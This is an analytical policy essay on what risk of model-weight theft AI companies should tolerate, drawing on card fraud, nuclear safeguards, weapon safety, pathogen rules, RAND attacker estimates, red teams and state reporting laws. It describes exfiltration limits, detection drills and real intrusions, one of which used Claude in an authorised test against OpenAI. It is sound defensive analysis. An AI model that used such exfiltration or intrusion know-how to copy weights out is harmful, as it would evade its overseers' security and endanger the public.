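Even the most careful organisations have access events. Many of the US networks that carry Secret and Top Secret information are disconnected from the internet, and automated tests regularly check that they stay that way. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication still occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. A company with ordinary offices, thousands of laptops and a public-facing service cannot expect to do better. If it promises to have no access events, it will break that promise, perhaps without noticing.

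Tolerating an event is reasonable only if the company contained it, meaning the intruder reached no weights, no keys that protect weights and none of the equipment that enforces the cap. If the intruder reached any of these, they got past the hard block, and the company should carry out the response it fixed in advance, such as disconnecting the servers. Larkfield could tolerate the theft of a password for its document server if none of the documents contained a key that protects weights.

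The company should still follow a fixed procedure after each tolerated event. It should cut off the intruder's access, find out how long it lasted and what was within reach, replace every key and password the intruder could have read, and close the route. It should also calculate the most data the intruder could have taken. An intruder who spent three days on a server capped at 100 kilobits per second could have taken at most 3.2 gigabytes, about 0.16% of a 2-terabyte file. The company should add this amount to a running total for each model, because a patient thief could collect the file in pieces over many visits. Greenblatt suggested a partial remedy for this: a company can regularly shuffle the order of the numbers in a model without changing how it behaves, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together easily.

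The calculation is important because, as the 1993 guide pointed out, a spy can encrypt information before leaking it, so an auditor may be able to estimate how much left without ever learning what it was. The guide also noted a weakness in the Orange Book, which required that a system be capable of auditing covert channels but not that anyone actually audit them. A company that tolerates events on condition that someone investigates them has to make sure the investigations happen.

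Turning the tolerance into a quota, such as 40 access events a year, can discourage people from reporting intrusions. A security team that has recorded 39 by November has a strong reason to call the next one a false alarm. Employees who have clicked on a malicious link may keep quiet for fear of spoiling their team's record, which gives the intruder days or weeks until somebody else notices. The English health service dropped its fines for "never events" for a similar reason. A quota also penalizes better monitoring, which could raise Larkfield's count from 40 events to 70.

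A time limit has fewer of these problems. Larkfield could accept any number of contained events but require its staff to cut off each intruder within 24 hours of the first sign. It would treat failure to report an event as the serious offence. A team could still cheat by recording the first sign late, so an outside auditor would have to check the logs of some events each year. Under Larkfield's cap, an intruder who stayed for one day could copy about one gigabyte, or one two-thousandth of the file.

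## How other fields decide what loss to accept

Banks, arms inspectors and weapon designers had to decide how much loss to accept long before AI companies did. Payment card fraud is the obvious precedent for tolerating some theft, since the card industry loses billions of dollars a year to it and still makes money. Nuclear weapon designers work to a stated chance of disaster that is above zero, even though their field looks like the obvious precedent for tolerating no loss. How far either example applies to model weights depends on the kind of loss, who suffers it and whether anyone notices.

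### Payment card fraud

Payment card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a release from a trade publication that surveys the industry. That was 6.43 cents for every $100 spent, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The rate was about 10 cents in the United States and about five elsewhere, partly because Americans buy more online, where fraud is easier. Australia lost about 7.2 cents per $100 in the year to June 2025, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

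The 6.43 cents is the result of many separate decisions by banks, card networks and shops, not a target anyone chose. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the payments writer McKenzie argues that a fraud director's target of zero would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing, because checks that stop thieves also drive away honest customers. Each extra box on a payment form loses some sales. A shop that required a handshake before every sale would stop foreign fraud gangs but lose nearly all of its customers.

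How much fraud a business should accept depends largely on its profit margin. If a software company sells a $100 product that costs it $10 to supply, it earns $90 on an honest order and loses $10 on a fraudulent one. It therefore gains on average from any order with less than a 90% chance of fraud. A shop that buys a games console for $95 and sells it for $100 should refuse any order with more than a 5% chance of fraud. These figures leave out the fees for disputed payments, but they explain why software sellers accept orders that a console shop would first check by phone.

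The system also rightly puts most of the cost on the shop, which decides how carefully to check its customers. When a thief uses a stolen card number, the bank refunds the cardholder and recovers the money from the company that processed the payment, which usually recovers it from the shop. McKenzie sees more room for regulation where companies don't bear the losses from their own decisions, as with identity theft, because they can then "spend other people's risk budgets". An AI company that guards its weights poorly does the same, since much of the damage from a theft would fall on outsiders.

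Some tolerated rates in the payment industry are explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment company skip the usual second proof of identity for an online payment that looks low-risk, but only while the company's fraud rate stays at or below a limit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) put the limit for card payments at 0.13% for amounts up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A company at the limit would lose an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment and 5 cents on a €500 one, so the tolerated rate falls quickly as the possible loss grows.

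Card networks also limit fraud and disputes at each shop. Every month Visa adds up a shop's fraud reports and customer disputes for payments made without the physical card, and divides the total by the number of such payments. Visa (2025) classed a ratio of 2.2% or more as excessive if the shop had at least 1,500 cases that month. It scheduled a cut in this threshold to 1.5% in April 2026 for the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. A shop above the limit has to tighten its controls.

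Such limits work because customers read their statements and complain. A business that takes a million payments a month at a fraud rate of 0.13% would see about 1,300 frauds, and chance alone would typically move that count by only about 36. If the rate rose to 0.15%, the extra 200 cases would stand out within weeks.

The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that the second proof of identity still stops the kinds of fraud regulators required it to prevent, but criminals have adapted by increasingly manipulating people into making the payments themselves. Fraud across all types of payment in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the money moved. Regulators could see the change in the figures and begin to respond, and no single loss had been a disaster.

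### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly turning civilian material into weapons. It measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes the material usable in a weapon.

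The IAEA does not tolerate the diversion of a significant quantity, but it does accept some chance of missing one. Inspectors who check a large store measure only a sample, and they choose its size to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of catching a diversion. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and the government has emptied eight of them. Inspectors who test three canisters have a 22% chance of finding an empty one. Testing eight raises the chance to 50%, and testing 25 raises it to 91%. The chances are lower if the government has refilled the canisters with something the instruments might not distinguish from plutonium.

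A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder cannot simply count canisters. Its operator has to measure everything and compare the result with the records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of sealed items, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a processing plant it is hardly ever zero, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

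The IAEA's allowance for missing nuclear material is meant to cover measurement error, not theft, but a government can hide a theft inside it, and the IAEA lists this among the known ways to conceal a diversion. A plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year has a standard error of 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. If the IAEA sets its alarm so that an honest plant triggers it only 1% of the time, the alarm sounds when measurements show at least about 18.6 kilograms missing. A government that took 8 kilograms would have only a 9% chance of setting it off. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

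Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components. According to NPEC (2025), a US think tank that criticises the IAEA's standards as too lax, the agency aims to detect the loss of such metal within one month. NPEC concluded that timely detection was impossible for this material. The IAEA's estimate leaves out the time to move the material and assemble the bomb, so the real gap may be smaller, but a state that had rehearsed those steps would be unlikely to need three weeks for them. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the IAEA may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

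An AI company can learn from both halves of this system. Its drives can be counted like sealed canisters, so if Larkfield owns 3,000 drives and can find only 2,999, it should investigate. But counting drives would not detect a thief who copied the weights, because the original file would still be in place.

Outgoing network traffic is more like plutonium in pipes, because a company can estimate how much should leave but will never match the estimate exactly. Suppose its records are accurate to within 1%. On a link capped at 100 kilobits per second, a thief who stayed within that margin would need about 500 years to take a 2-terabyte file. On an uncapped link carrying a gigabit per second, the thief would need less than three weeks. A tolerated discrepancy is safe only if it is small compared with what a thief needs, which is not the case at the plutonium plant.

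### Nuclear weapon safety

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Conventional explosives in some of the weapons went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material. Two years later, another B-52 with four weapons crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland. There was no nuclear explosion in either accident, or in any of the 32 that the US military has acknowledged, but earlier accidents had already shown that designers could not foresee everything. In 1964, for example, an aircraft slid on an icy runway and caught fire, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat.

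Less than two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the US military with the nuclear weapon builders, issued two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. His letter, quoted in Wolfgang (2012), *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, set a maximum chance of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and use, and one in a million in each accident, such as a crash or a fire. If each of the 32 acknowledged accidents had involved one weapon that only just met the second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000.

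According to Wolfgang, directly verifying a one-in-a-million failure rate for a weapon would mean testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories would ever make. Designers instead put two independent safety systems in a row, each with no more than one chance in 1,000 of failing. They shield the firing circuits from stray electricity and choose an arming signal unlike anything that lightning or an ordinary power supply would produce. They also design a vital part to break early in a fire, before the shielding gives way.

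The method assumes that the two systems fail independently. This assumption is weaker for theft than for an accident such as a fire, because a thief deliberately tries to defeat both systems. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance of defeating either system alone, but someone skilled enough to defeat the first would also defeat the second one time in ten. The combined chance is then one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one in a million that the accident calculation gives. An attacker may also know the secret arming signal. Walske's numbers do not cover theft or sabotage, which the military guards against with security forces and coded locks.

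Even for accidents, the stated odds rest heavily on judgement. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, explains that the risk of an event that has never happened is hard to estimate because there is little data, engineers may overlook some ways for things to go wrong, and human error is hard to include. Not every weapon met the stated limit, either. The expert review *Nuclear weapon safety* found that the government would have to modify or retire most of the weapons then in the stockpile to satisfy the modern criteria. For some weapons, experts lacked the data for a credible analysis.

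The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes an earlier report that required expected deaths from accidental nuclear detonations to be no greater than the number of Americans killed each year by natural disasters. If natural disasters killed 500 people a year and a detonation would kill 100,000, that rule would allow a 0.5% chance of detonation each year, or 22% over 50 years, which few people would call safe. Deriving an acceptable probability of weight theft from expected harm could lead to the same problem, because a rule that sounds strict can permit a large chance of catastrophe within a lifetime.

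### The design basis threat

Governments take a different approach to deliberate attacks on nuclear sites. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat "with high assurance". It revises the description when it thinks the danger has changed. The *Purpose and scope* section on nuclear security in the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to design their protection against two such threats, sabotage that would release radiation and theft of nuclear material. According to NRC (2007), the theft threat generally applies only to the plants that handle the most weapons-usable material, while the sabotage threat generally applies to power reactors as well.

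The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses which attackers a nuclear site must be able to repel. Its public rule describes them only in general terms and keeps details such as their number secret. NRC inspectors stage mock attacks to test whether a site can repel them, so nobody has to estimate how likely a real attack is. RAND's attacker classes work in much the same way, except that an AI company can choose its own class.

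The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule does not count any risk from stronger attackers. A separate NRC rule excuses reactor operators from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Anthropic similarly excludes attacks by capable states from its security standard. But a reactor operator can expect the armed forces to deal with an invading army, while no US agency has a comparable duty to stop a foreign intelligence service inside a private company's network.

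A government could close that gap by defining the same threat for every site that could cause a catastrophe and dividing responsibility for defending against it. A frontier AI company might have a legal duty to stop every OC3 attack and most OC4 attacks, while intelligence agencies would be responsible for the rest. If a state then stole the weights, it would at least be clear who had failed.

The Code of Federal Regulations also states the residual risk in words. Operators must provide high assurance that their handling of nuclear material does not create an "unreasonable risk" to public health and safety. The US government has considered using probabilities instead. Congress had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examine security at the sites that store nuclear weapons. The Council's report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011),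 advised against designing that security with probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. The main reason was that nobody has a sound basis for listing the strategies that a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" might use, or for estimating their odds of success.

The council still recommended borrowing some of the method's tools to find weaknesses, inventing a wide range of attack scenarios, and tracking what an attacker could learn about each site. It also found that the security expansion after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had raised costs at an unsustainable rate and hindered the sites' main work. A threat description that keeps growing can become as expensive as a target of zero. The council left cybersecurity largely aside, but its objection to attack probabilities applies at least as well to hackers as to armed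 raiders.

### Dangerous pathogens

US laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. They must report every theft, loss (material they cannot account for) and release, including any exposure of a worker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must notify the government of a release immediately. For a theft or loss, they must estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared, identify the room it was in, and file a full form within seven days.

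In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. None of the releases made anyone ill or spread beyond a laboratory. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2022) reported similar figures for 2018, with no thefts, eight losses and 193 releases. The FBI looked into all eight losses and found no link to a crime.

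The government has set no acceptable number of losses or releases. An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code requires laboratories to secure these materials according to their risk, while keeping the burden on legitimate research low. In practice the programme tolerates a release if the laboratory reports and contains it. Reported releases rose by about 40% between 2018 and 2024, which could mean laboratories had more accidents or reported more of them. A fixed limit of, say, 200 a year would have given staff a reason not to report the 73 above it.

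The system is much weaker at detecting theft. Bacteria are as easy to multiply as model weights are to copy, so a thief needs only a trace, and the laboratory's stock looks the same afterwards. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had authorised access to the spores, although a later expert review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where they came from. If the FBI was right, no inventory had revealed the theft.

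Still, the absence of reported thefts is some evidence about insiders. In 2024 the programme had 8,902 people cleared for access, and it refused 18 others that year after background checks. If each cleared person had a 0.5% yearly chance of stealing, the figure assumed for Larkfield's technicians, there would have been about 45 thefts. Either vetted staff are far more trustworthy than that, or most thefts go unnoticed. Larkfield cannot fully rely on its own staff being as trustworthy, because a stolen frontier model might have several very rich buyers, while a stolen culture has few buyers.

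### Where weight theft fits

The five fields differ mainly in six ways, and weight theft has an unfavourable answer to all of them.

| Field | Size of losses | Reversible? | Insurable? | Who bears the harm | Are losses observed? | Does an adversary adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Many small ones | Yes, by refunds | Yes | Mostly the shops that choose the checks | Nearly always | Yes, and the figures show it |
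| Diversion of nuclear material | One large one, or small ones that add up to it | Only until someone builds a bomb | No | People in other countries | Sometimes too late | Yes, and it may run the plant |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | One enormous one | No | No | People nearby | Always | No |
| Attack on a nuclear site | One large one | No | In part | People nearby, or anyone if material is stolen | Usually; a quiet insider theft might not be | Yes |
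| Dangerous pathogens | Many small releases, and perhaps one disastrous theft | Usually for releases, not for theft | In part | Staff first, then the public | Releases mostly; theft poorly | Only in theft |
| Weight theft | One large one | No | At most the company's own loss | Largely people outside the company | Possibly never | Yes |

The closest match to weight theft is the theft of a pathogen, because a pathogen is also easy to copy and its theft is hard to notice and impossible to undo. An accidental nuclear explosion is similar in most ways, but it involves no adversary and nobody could overlook it. Card fraud also involves an adaptive adversary, but it differs from weight theft in ways that make a tolerated rate workable. A shop can drop a check, watch what happens to fraud and restore the check a month later. A company that tried this with its weights could lose them in the first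 week and learn nothing, because the theft might stay hidden.

McKenzie's argument therefore applies to the many small losses around a model, such as fake accounts, distillation and stolen office passwords. A company can count most of these, and stricter customer checks cost it sales, as they do a shop. The argument does not justify tolerating full theft of the weights in the same way. McKenzie's point that security spending eventually buys too little to be worth it still holds, and the Gordon-Loeb model also implies it. But the company would have to count everyone's losses, and it could not find the right level by trial and error.

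### Residual risk in the fields that fear a single loss

People who favour a stated tolerance can reply that even the fields with the most to lose accept some risk. Walske accepted one chance in a billion. The IAEA accepts at least one chance in ten of missing an emptied canister, and sometimes four in five. The NRC accepts whatever risk remains beyond its defined threat. The National Research Council wrote that no technical method could settle how much risk to accept and that the decision belonged to the government. It also asked the department in charge for a clearer and faster process for accepting risk. Outside the nuclear field, Sweden pursued Vision Zero through interim ceilings on road deaths, and the Orange Book allowed slow leaks of classified information. Guarding model weights like nuclear weapons would therefore mean very strict security that still accepts some risk of theft.

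This reply is enough to reject a literal demand for zero. It gives much weaker support for publishing a probability of theft, because none of the five fields limits the chance that a deliberate attacker will cause a rare, disastrous loss. The card industry's numbers cover losses it can count, Walske's cover accidents, and the IAEA's cover how well inspectors detect a diversion, not how likely a government is to attempt one. The NRC has had a design basis threat for more than four decades without attaching a probability to it, even though its engineers routinely use probabilities for reactor accidents.

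Hellman, a cryptographer who has spent decades studying the risk of nuclear war, argues that even a crude estimate of that risk is useful because the possible values span such a wide range. He writes that a one-in-100-million yearly chance that nuclear deterrence fails would be acceptable, but a 1% yearly chance would make a nuclear war within a child's 85-year lifetime more likely than not. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten or even a hundred is enough to distinguish these cases. For weight theft, the values in dispute lie much closer together. If a board is deciding whether to accept a 2% yearly chance, an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is little help, because the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

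The nuclear field also has a public body that accepts the residual risk on everyone's behalf, which AI companies lack. The NRC answers to Congress if it wrongly decides that an operator has provided high assurance, whereas an AI company that decides its own security is good enough answers mainly to its shareholders. For the people who would bear the external harm, that difference probably matters more than whether the accepted risk is stated as a number.

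### What AI companies could borrow

Walske's method suits accidental leaks of weights, such as when an employee uploads a file to public storage or sends an old drive to the recycler unencrypted. Larkfield could require two independent checks on every discarded drive, each of which misses one unencrypted drive in 1,000. If staff forgot to encrypt one drive in ten and Larkfield discarded 500 drives a year, an unencrypted drive would slip through about once in 20,000 years. Larkfield could test each check on a few thousand drives and publish the figure with some confidence. The figure would not cover a technician who meant to steal a drive and knew how both checks worked.

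The design basis threat is the best model for the deliberate part of the risk. It would turn RAND's classes, which companies may choose to consult, into a requirement that a regulator enforces. A regulator could adopt it before anyone agrees on probabilities, but someone would still need to take responsibility for attackers more capable than those it covers.

The pathogen reporting rules could apply to AI companies almost unchanged. A company would report every access event to a government office within days and estimate what the intruder could have reached. The office would publish yearly counts without setting a quota. This would give Congress much of what Khanna asked companies for in his letters, and it would let companies learn from one another's intrusions, which they have little reason to reveal on their own. The office would have to be cautious about interpreting a year with no reported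 thefts, since pathogen laboratories have reported such years too.

The IAEA's detection probability is the most useful number to adopt, because it applies to an intelligent opponent and a regulator can test it. Inspectors could plant dummy files the size of a model's weights inside a company's network, try to smuggle them out by different routes, and record how often the company noticed. Showing with 95% confidence that the company catches at least nine attempts in ten would take 29 attempts, all caught. Only detection before the copy is complete should count, because a thief with all the weights can start using them within hours, whereas a state needs a week or more to turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts.

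## Can the probability of theft be measured?

Planting dummy files in Larkfield's network would show how often the company catches someone smuggling files out. The yearly probability of theft also depends on how often attackers try and how many of them reach the weights. Evidence on these points could come from past thefts, expert judgement or staged attacks, but the companies hold most of it.

### The record of leaks and thefts

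In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of a company with early access to a Mistral model put a compressed copy online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed it was genuine. Nobody broke in, but both cases fit the definition of full theft. The public heard about them because the leakers wanted to share the models, whereas an intelligence service that copied a model would want to keep it secret.

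Apart from such leaks, there are no publicly documented thefts of model weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report, so they probably would not have missed a case documented before December 2025. In autumn 2026, Alper still found few known cases of hostile actors stealing weights.

The best-known intrusion of 2026 did not reach the weights. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because it considered the model capable of dangerous cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private chat group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. They used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at another company. They built simple websites with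 the model and reportedly had access to other unreleased models. Anthropic said it had no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's environment.

Access events like this one are much more common than thefts, but using them to estimate the chance of theft requires knowing what share of them lead to theft. Nobody knows that share, because no theft by an intruder has been confirmed. With ten serious intrusions a year, Larkfield's yearly chance of theft would be about 10% if one in 100 led to the weights being stolen, and about 0.1% if one in 10,000 did.

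### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that six companies each guarded frontier weights for three years, or 18 company-years in total, and nobody stole any. If the chance of theft is *p* per company per year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^18. That is 40% if *p* is 5%, 15% if *p* is 10%, and 5% if *p* is about 15%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 15% a year.

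Even that assumes that every theft becomes known. The record limits the rate of known thefts to 15%, so if only a quarter of thefts become known, the true rate could be as high as 61%.

| Company-years without a known theft | Highest yearly rate consistent with the record, if every theft becomes known | If a quarter become known |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 61% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 23% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
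| 300 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

A company that claims a 1% yearly chance of theft would need about 300 company-years without a theft to support that figure from the record alone. Six companies would take 50 years to build such a record, or 200 years if only a quarter of thefts became known.

A quarter may be too high an estimate of the share of state thefts that become known. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected operations systematically underestimates the most advanced ones. If one theft in ten became known, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no known case in 18 company-years even if every company's weights were stolen every year. The clean record therefore could not rule out any rate of theft up to one per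 company per year.

The risk was also probably lower in the early years than it is today, because a frontier model was worth less to a foreign state in 2023 than in 2026 and attackers now have AI tools that they lacked then. Counting a leak like LLaMA's as a single theft in the 18 company-years would raise the highest rate consistent with the record from 15% to 24%.

The record still provides a little information. An analyst who initially considered yearly theft rates of 5% and 10% equally likely should put the odds at about 73 to 27 in favour of 5% after 18 company-years without a known theft. If only a quarter of thefts become known, the odds are only about 56 to 44.

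### What RAND's experts estimated

Without a useful record, analysts have to rely on experts, as RAND did for the feasibility scores behind its security levels. Of its 32 interviewees, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, 12 came from national security or the information security industry, four were independent AI experts, and two specialised in insider threats. After collecting the experts' first scores, RAND showed them its drafts, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

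Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores, so RAND could not calculate true averages. It described the results as a "center of mass" of expert opinion and discarded claims that known attacks had disproved.

Each score stands for a range of probabilities, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of an attacker who finds and exploits a flaw in the software that runs a model. An amateur has a chance of less than 20%, while the most capable states have a chance of more than 80%. The full set of scores in the RAND study covers many less obvious methods:

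| Method of attack | OC1 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the software that runs the model | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Finding a less secure extra copy of sensitive data | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
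| Breaking the physical protection of hardware | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. If a method targets a specific defence, the experts assumed that the company had it. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remain, so the figures are not the chance of losing the weights. They also account for whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and danger, and they describe the most capable attacker in each class. A crime syndicate could therefore have a 60–80% chance of recruiting a useful employee somewhere in the industry but a much smaller chance of stealing weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose security recent assessments put near SL3.

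Multiplying the scores for each step doesn't give a reliable probability of theft either. If a theft took three steps, each with a 60–80% chance of success, the thief would succeed between 22% and 51% of the time, but only if the steps were independent. They rarely are, because a team skilled enough for one step is likely to manage the next, and a thief who fails with one method can try another.

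RAND's lowest score, 1, covers any chance of success from zero to 20%, so it could describe both a military takeover by amateurs and an attack that works one time in ten. RAND nevertheless treated a score of 1 as infeasible when it decided which attacks a company had to defend against at each security level. If five OC3 groups each tried an attack with a one-in-ten chance of success in a year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. RAND's later revisions may have caught the worst cases, but the scores alone cannot show that a risk is below 1%.

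The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of staff, and especially about side channels and whether attackers could have a large supply of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks specific to AI systems. They also agreed much more about criminals than about states, so expert judgement is most reliable for attackers whom a competent company can already stop.

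Another common approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. An analyst might say that an exploit giving remote control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and infer that a thief with less money will fail. RAND warned that this misjudges states, which develop such tools once and reuse them. Attacking one more target costs them far less than the price of the tool.

Expert estimates can be improved by testing the experts. Researchers on nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions sometimes ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who answer accurately and admit what they don't know. RAND's procedure included no such step, but one could be added, because some related questions have answers within months, such as how many of next year's test attackers will reach the weight servers.

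### What staged attacks can show

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI found a flaw connected to Discourse, a third-party forum service that OpenAI used. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), the researchers used Claude to help take over an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached OpenAI's private code repositories. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid the researchers $6,500.

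The test proved that a small team could get from a public forum to OpenAI's private code, and no expert's confidence could have outweighed that evidence. The article does not report that the researchers reached any weights, and their route may have had no connection to the servers that hold them. A thief with the same access might or might not have found a password in the code that led further.

Red teams, testers who imitate real attackers, prove much more when they succeed than when they fail. A team that gets in shows that attackers of at least that skill can do the same, while a team that fails shows only that it didn't find a way in the time it had.

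Suppose Larkfield lets a red team start from an ordinary employee's laptop ten times, and it reaches the weight servers twice. The best estimate of the team's success rate is 20%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 56%. Larkfield then closes both routes, so the estimate no longer describes its network. If the red team fails in the next ten attempts, the rate may still be as high as 26%, so repeated tests improve Larkfield's security more than its knowledge of the probability.

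Red teams also work under rules that thieves ignore. Testers cannot blackmail an employee or threaten a guard. They can offer a fake bribe, but this is a better test of whether staff report the offer than of whether anyone would take real money. A company can hire enough testers to match an OC3 operation, though no company can imitate an OC5 one. A rich company could pay for a test on the scale of OC4, but its testers would lack the legal protection and the power to intercept communications that states provide.

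Exfiltration drills with dummy files give better numbers because they test a narrower question and a company can repeat them dozens of times. The results apply only to an attacker who has already reached the files and uses a route the testers thought of. They would still be informative about a defence that must work however the attacker got in.

No test can show how often attackers try to steal model weights. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but that figure is old and doesn't show how many targeted companies. Khanna's request for every known attempt to reach model weights would provide the most relevant evidence, although it would miss attempts that nobody noticed. Even if Larkfield knew for certain that its defences stop 90% of state operations, the yearly chance of theft would still depend on the number of operations,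 at 10% with one a year and 41% with five.

### Assessors and auditors

To check a company's estimate, outsiders need access to its test results and records. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

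These arrangements give outsiders a better view than they have ever had, but the assessors specialise in how AI models behave or work internally. Judging whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a data centre takes different skills. An assessor with employee-like access might still learn things relevant to theft, such as how many people can actually read the weights or whether staff bypass the company's published rules. Critics of Anthropic's insider exclusions had to argue from the wording of a policy, but an embedded assessor could check how many people the exclusions cover.

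*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first compulsory audits of large AI developers in the United States. From January 2028, any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation must hire an independent auditor every year. The company must also publish a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

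An Illinois auditor could therefore find that Larkfield never searched its technicians, although it had promised to in its framework. If Larkfield had promised nothing about technicians there, the auditor might find full compliance. The law sets no minimum strength for weight security and requires no estimate of the probability of theft. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but Levi and colleagues mention no requirement for expertise in espionage. The audits should make companies' descriptions of their defences more accurate, which would help anyone who later tries to estimate the risk.

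### Which thefts companies must report

A law that required companies to report every theft would increase the share of thefts that become known, but the American laws on frontier AI do not go that far. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must also report harm from a realised catastrophic risk, which covers disasters that seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

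The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same condition for reporting weight theft but gives companies only 72 hours to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the bill behind the audit law, repeats the condition. If a foreign agency copied Larkfield's best model and quietly used it to speed up its own research, nobody would be injured, and Larkfield would not have to report the theft under any of these provisions. It would have to report if the stolen model later contributed to a death, but it might have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

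The narrow wording was deliberate. As first signed in December 2025, the New York law made theft of weights and unauthorised access to them reportable if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the amendment that followed in January 2026. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature also narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53, late in the process, to those that result in harm.

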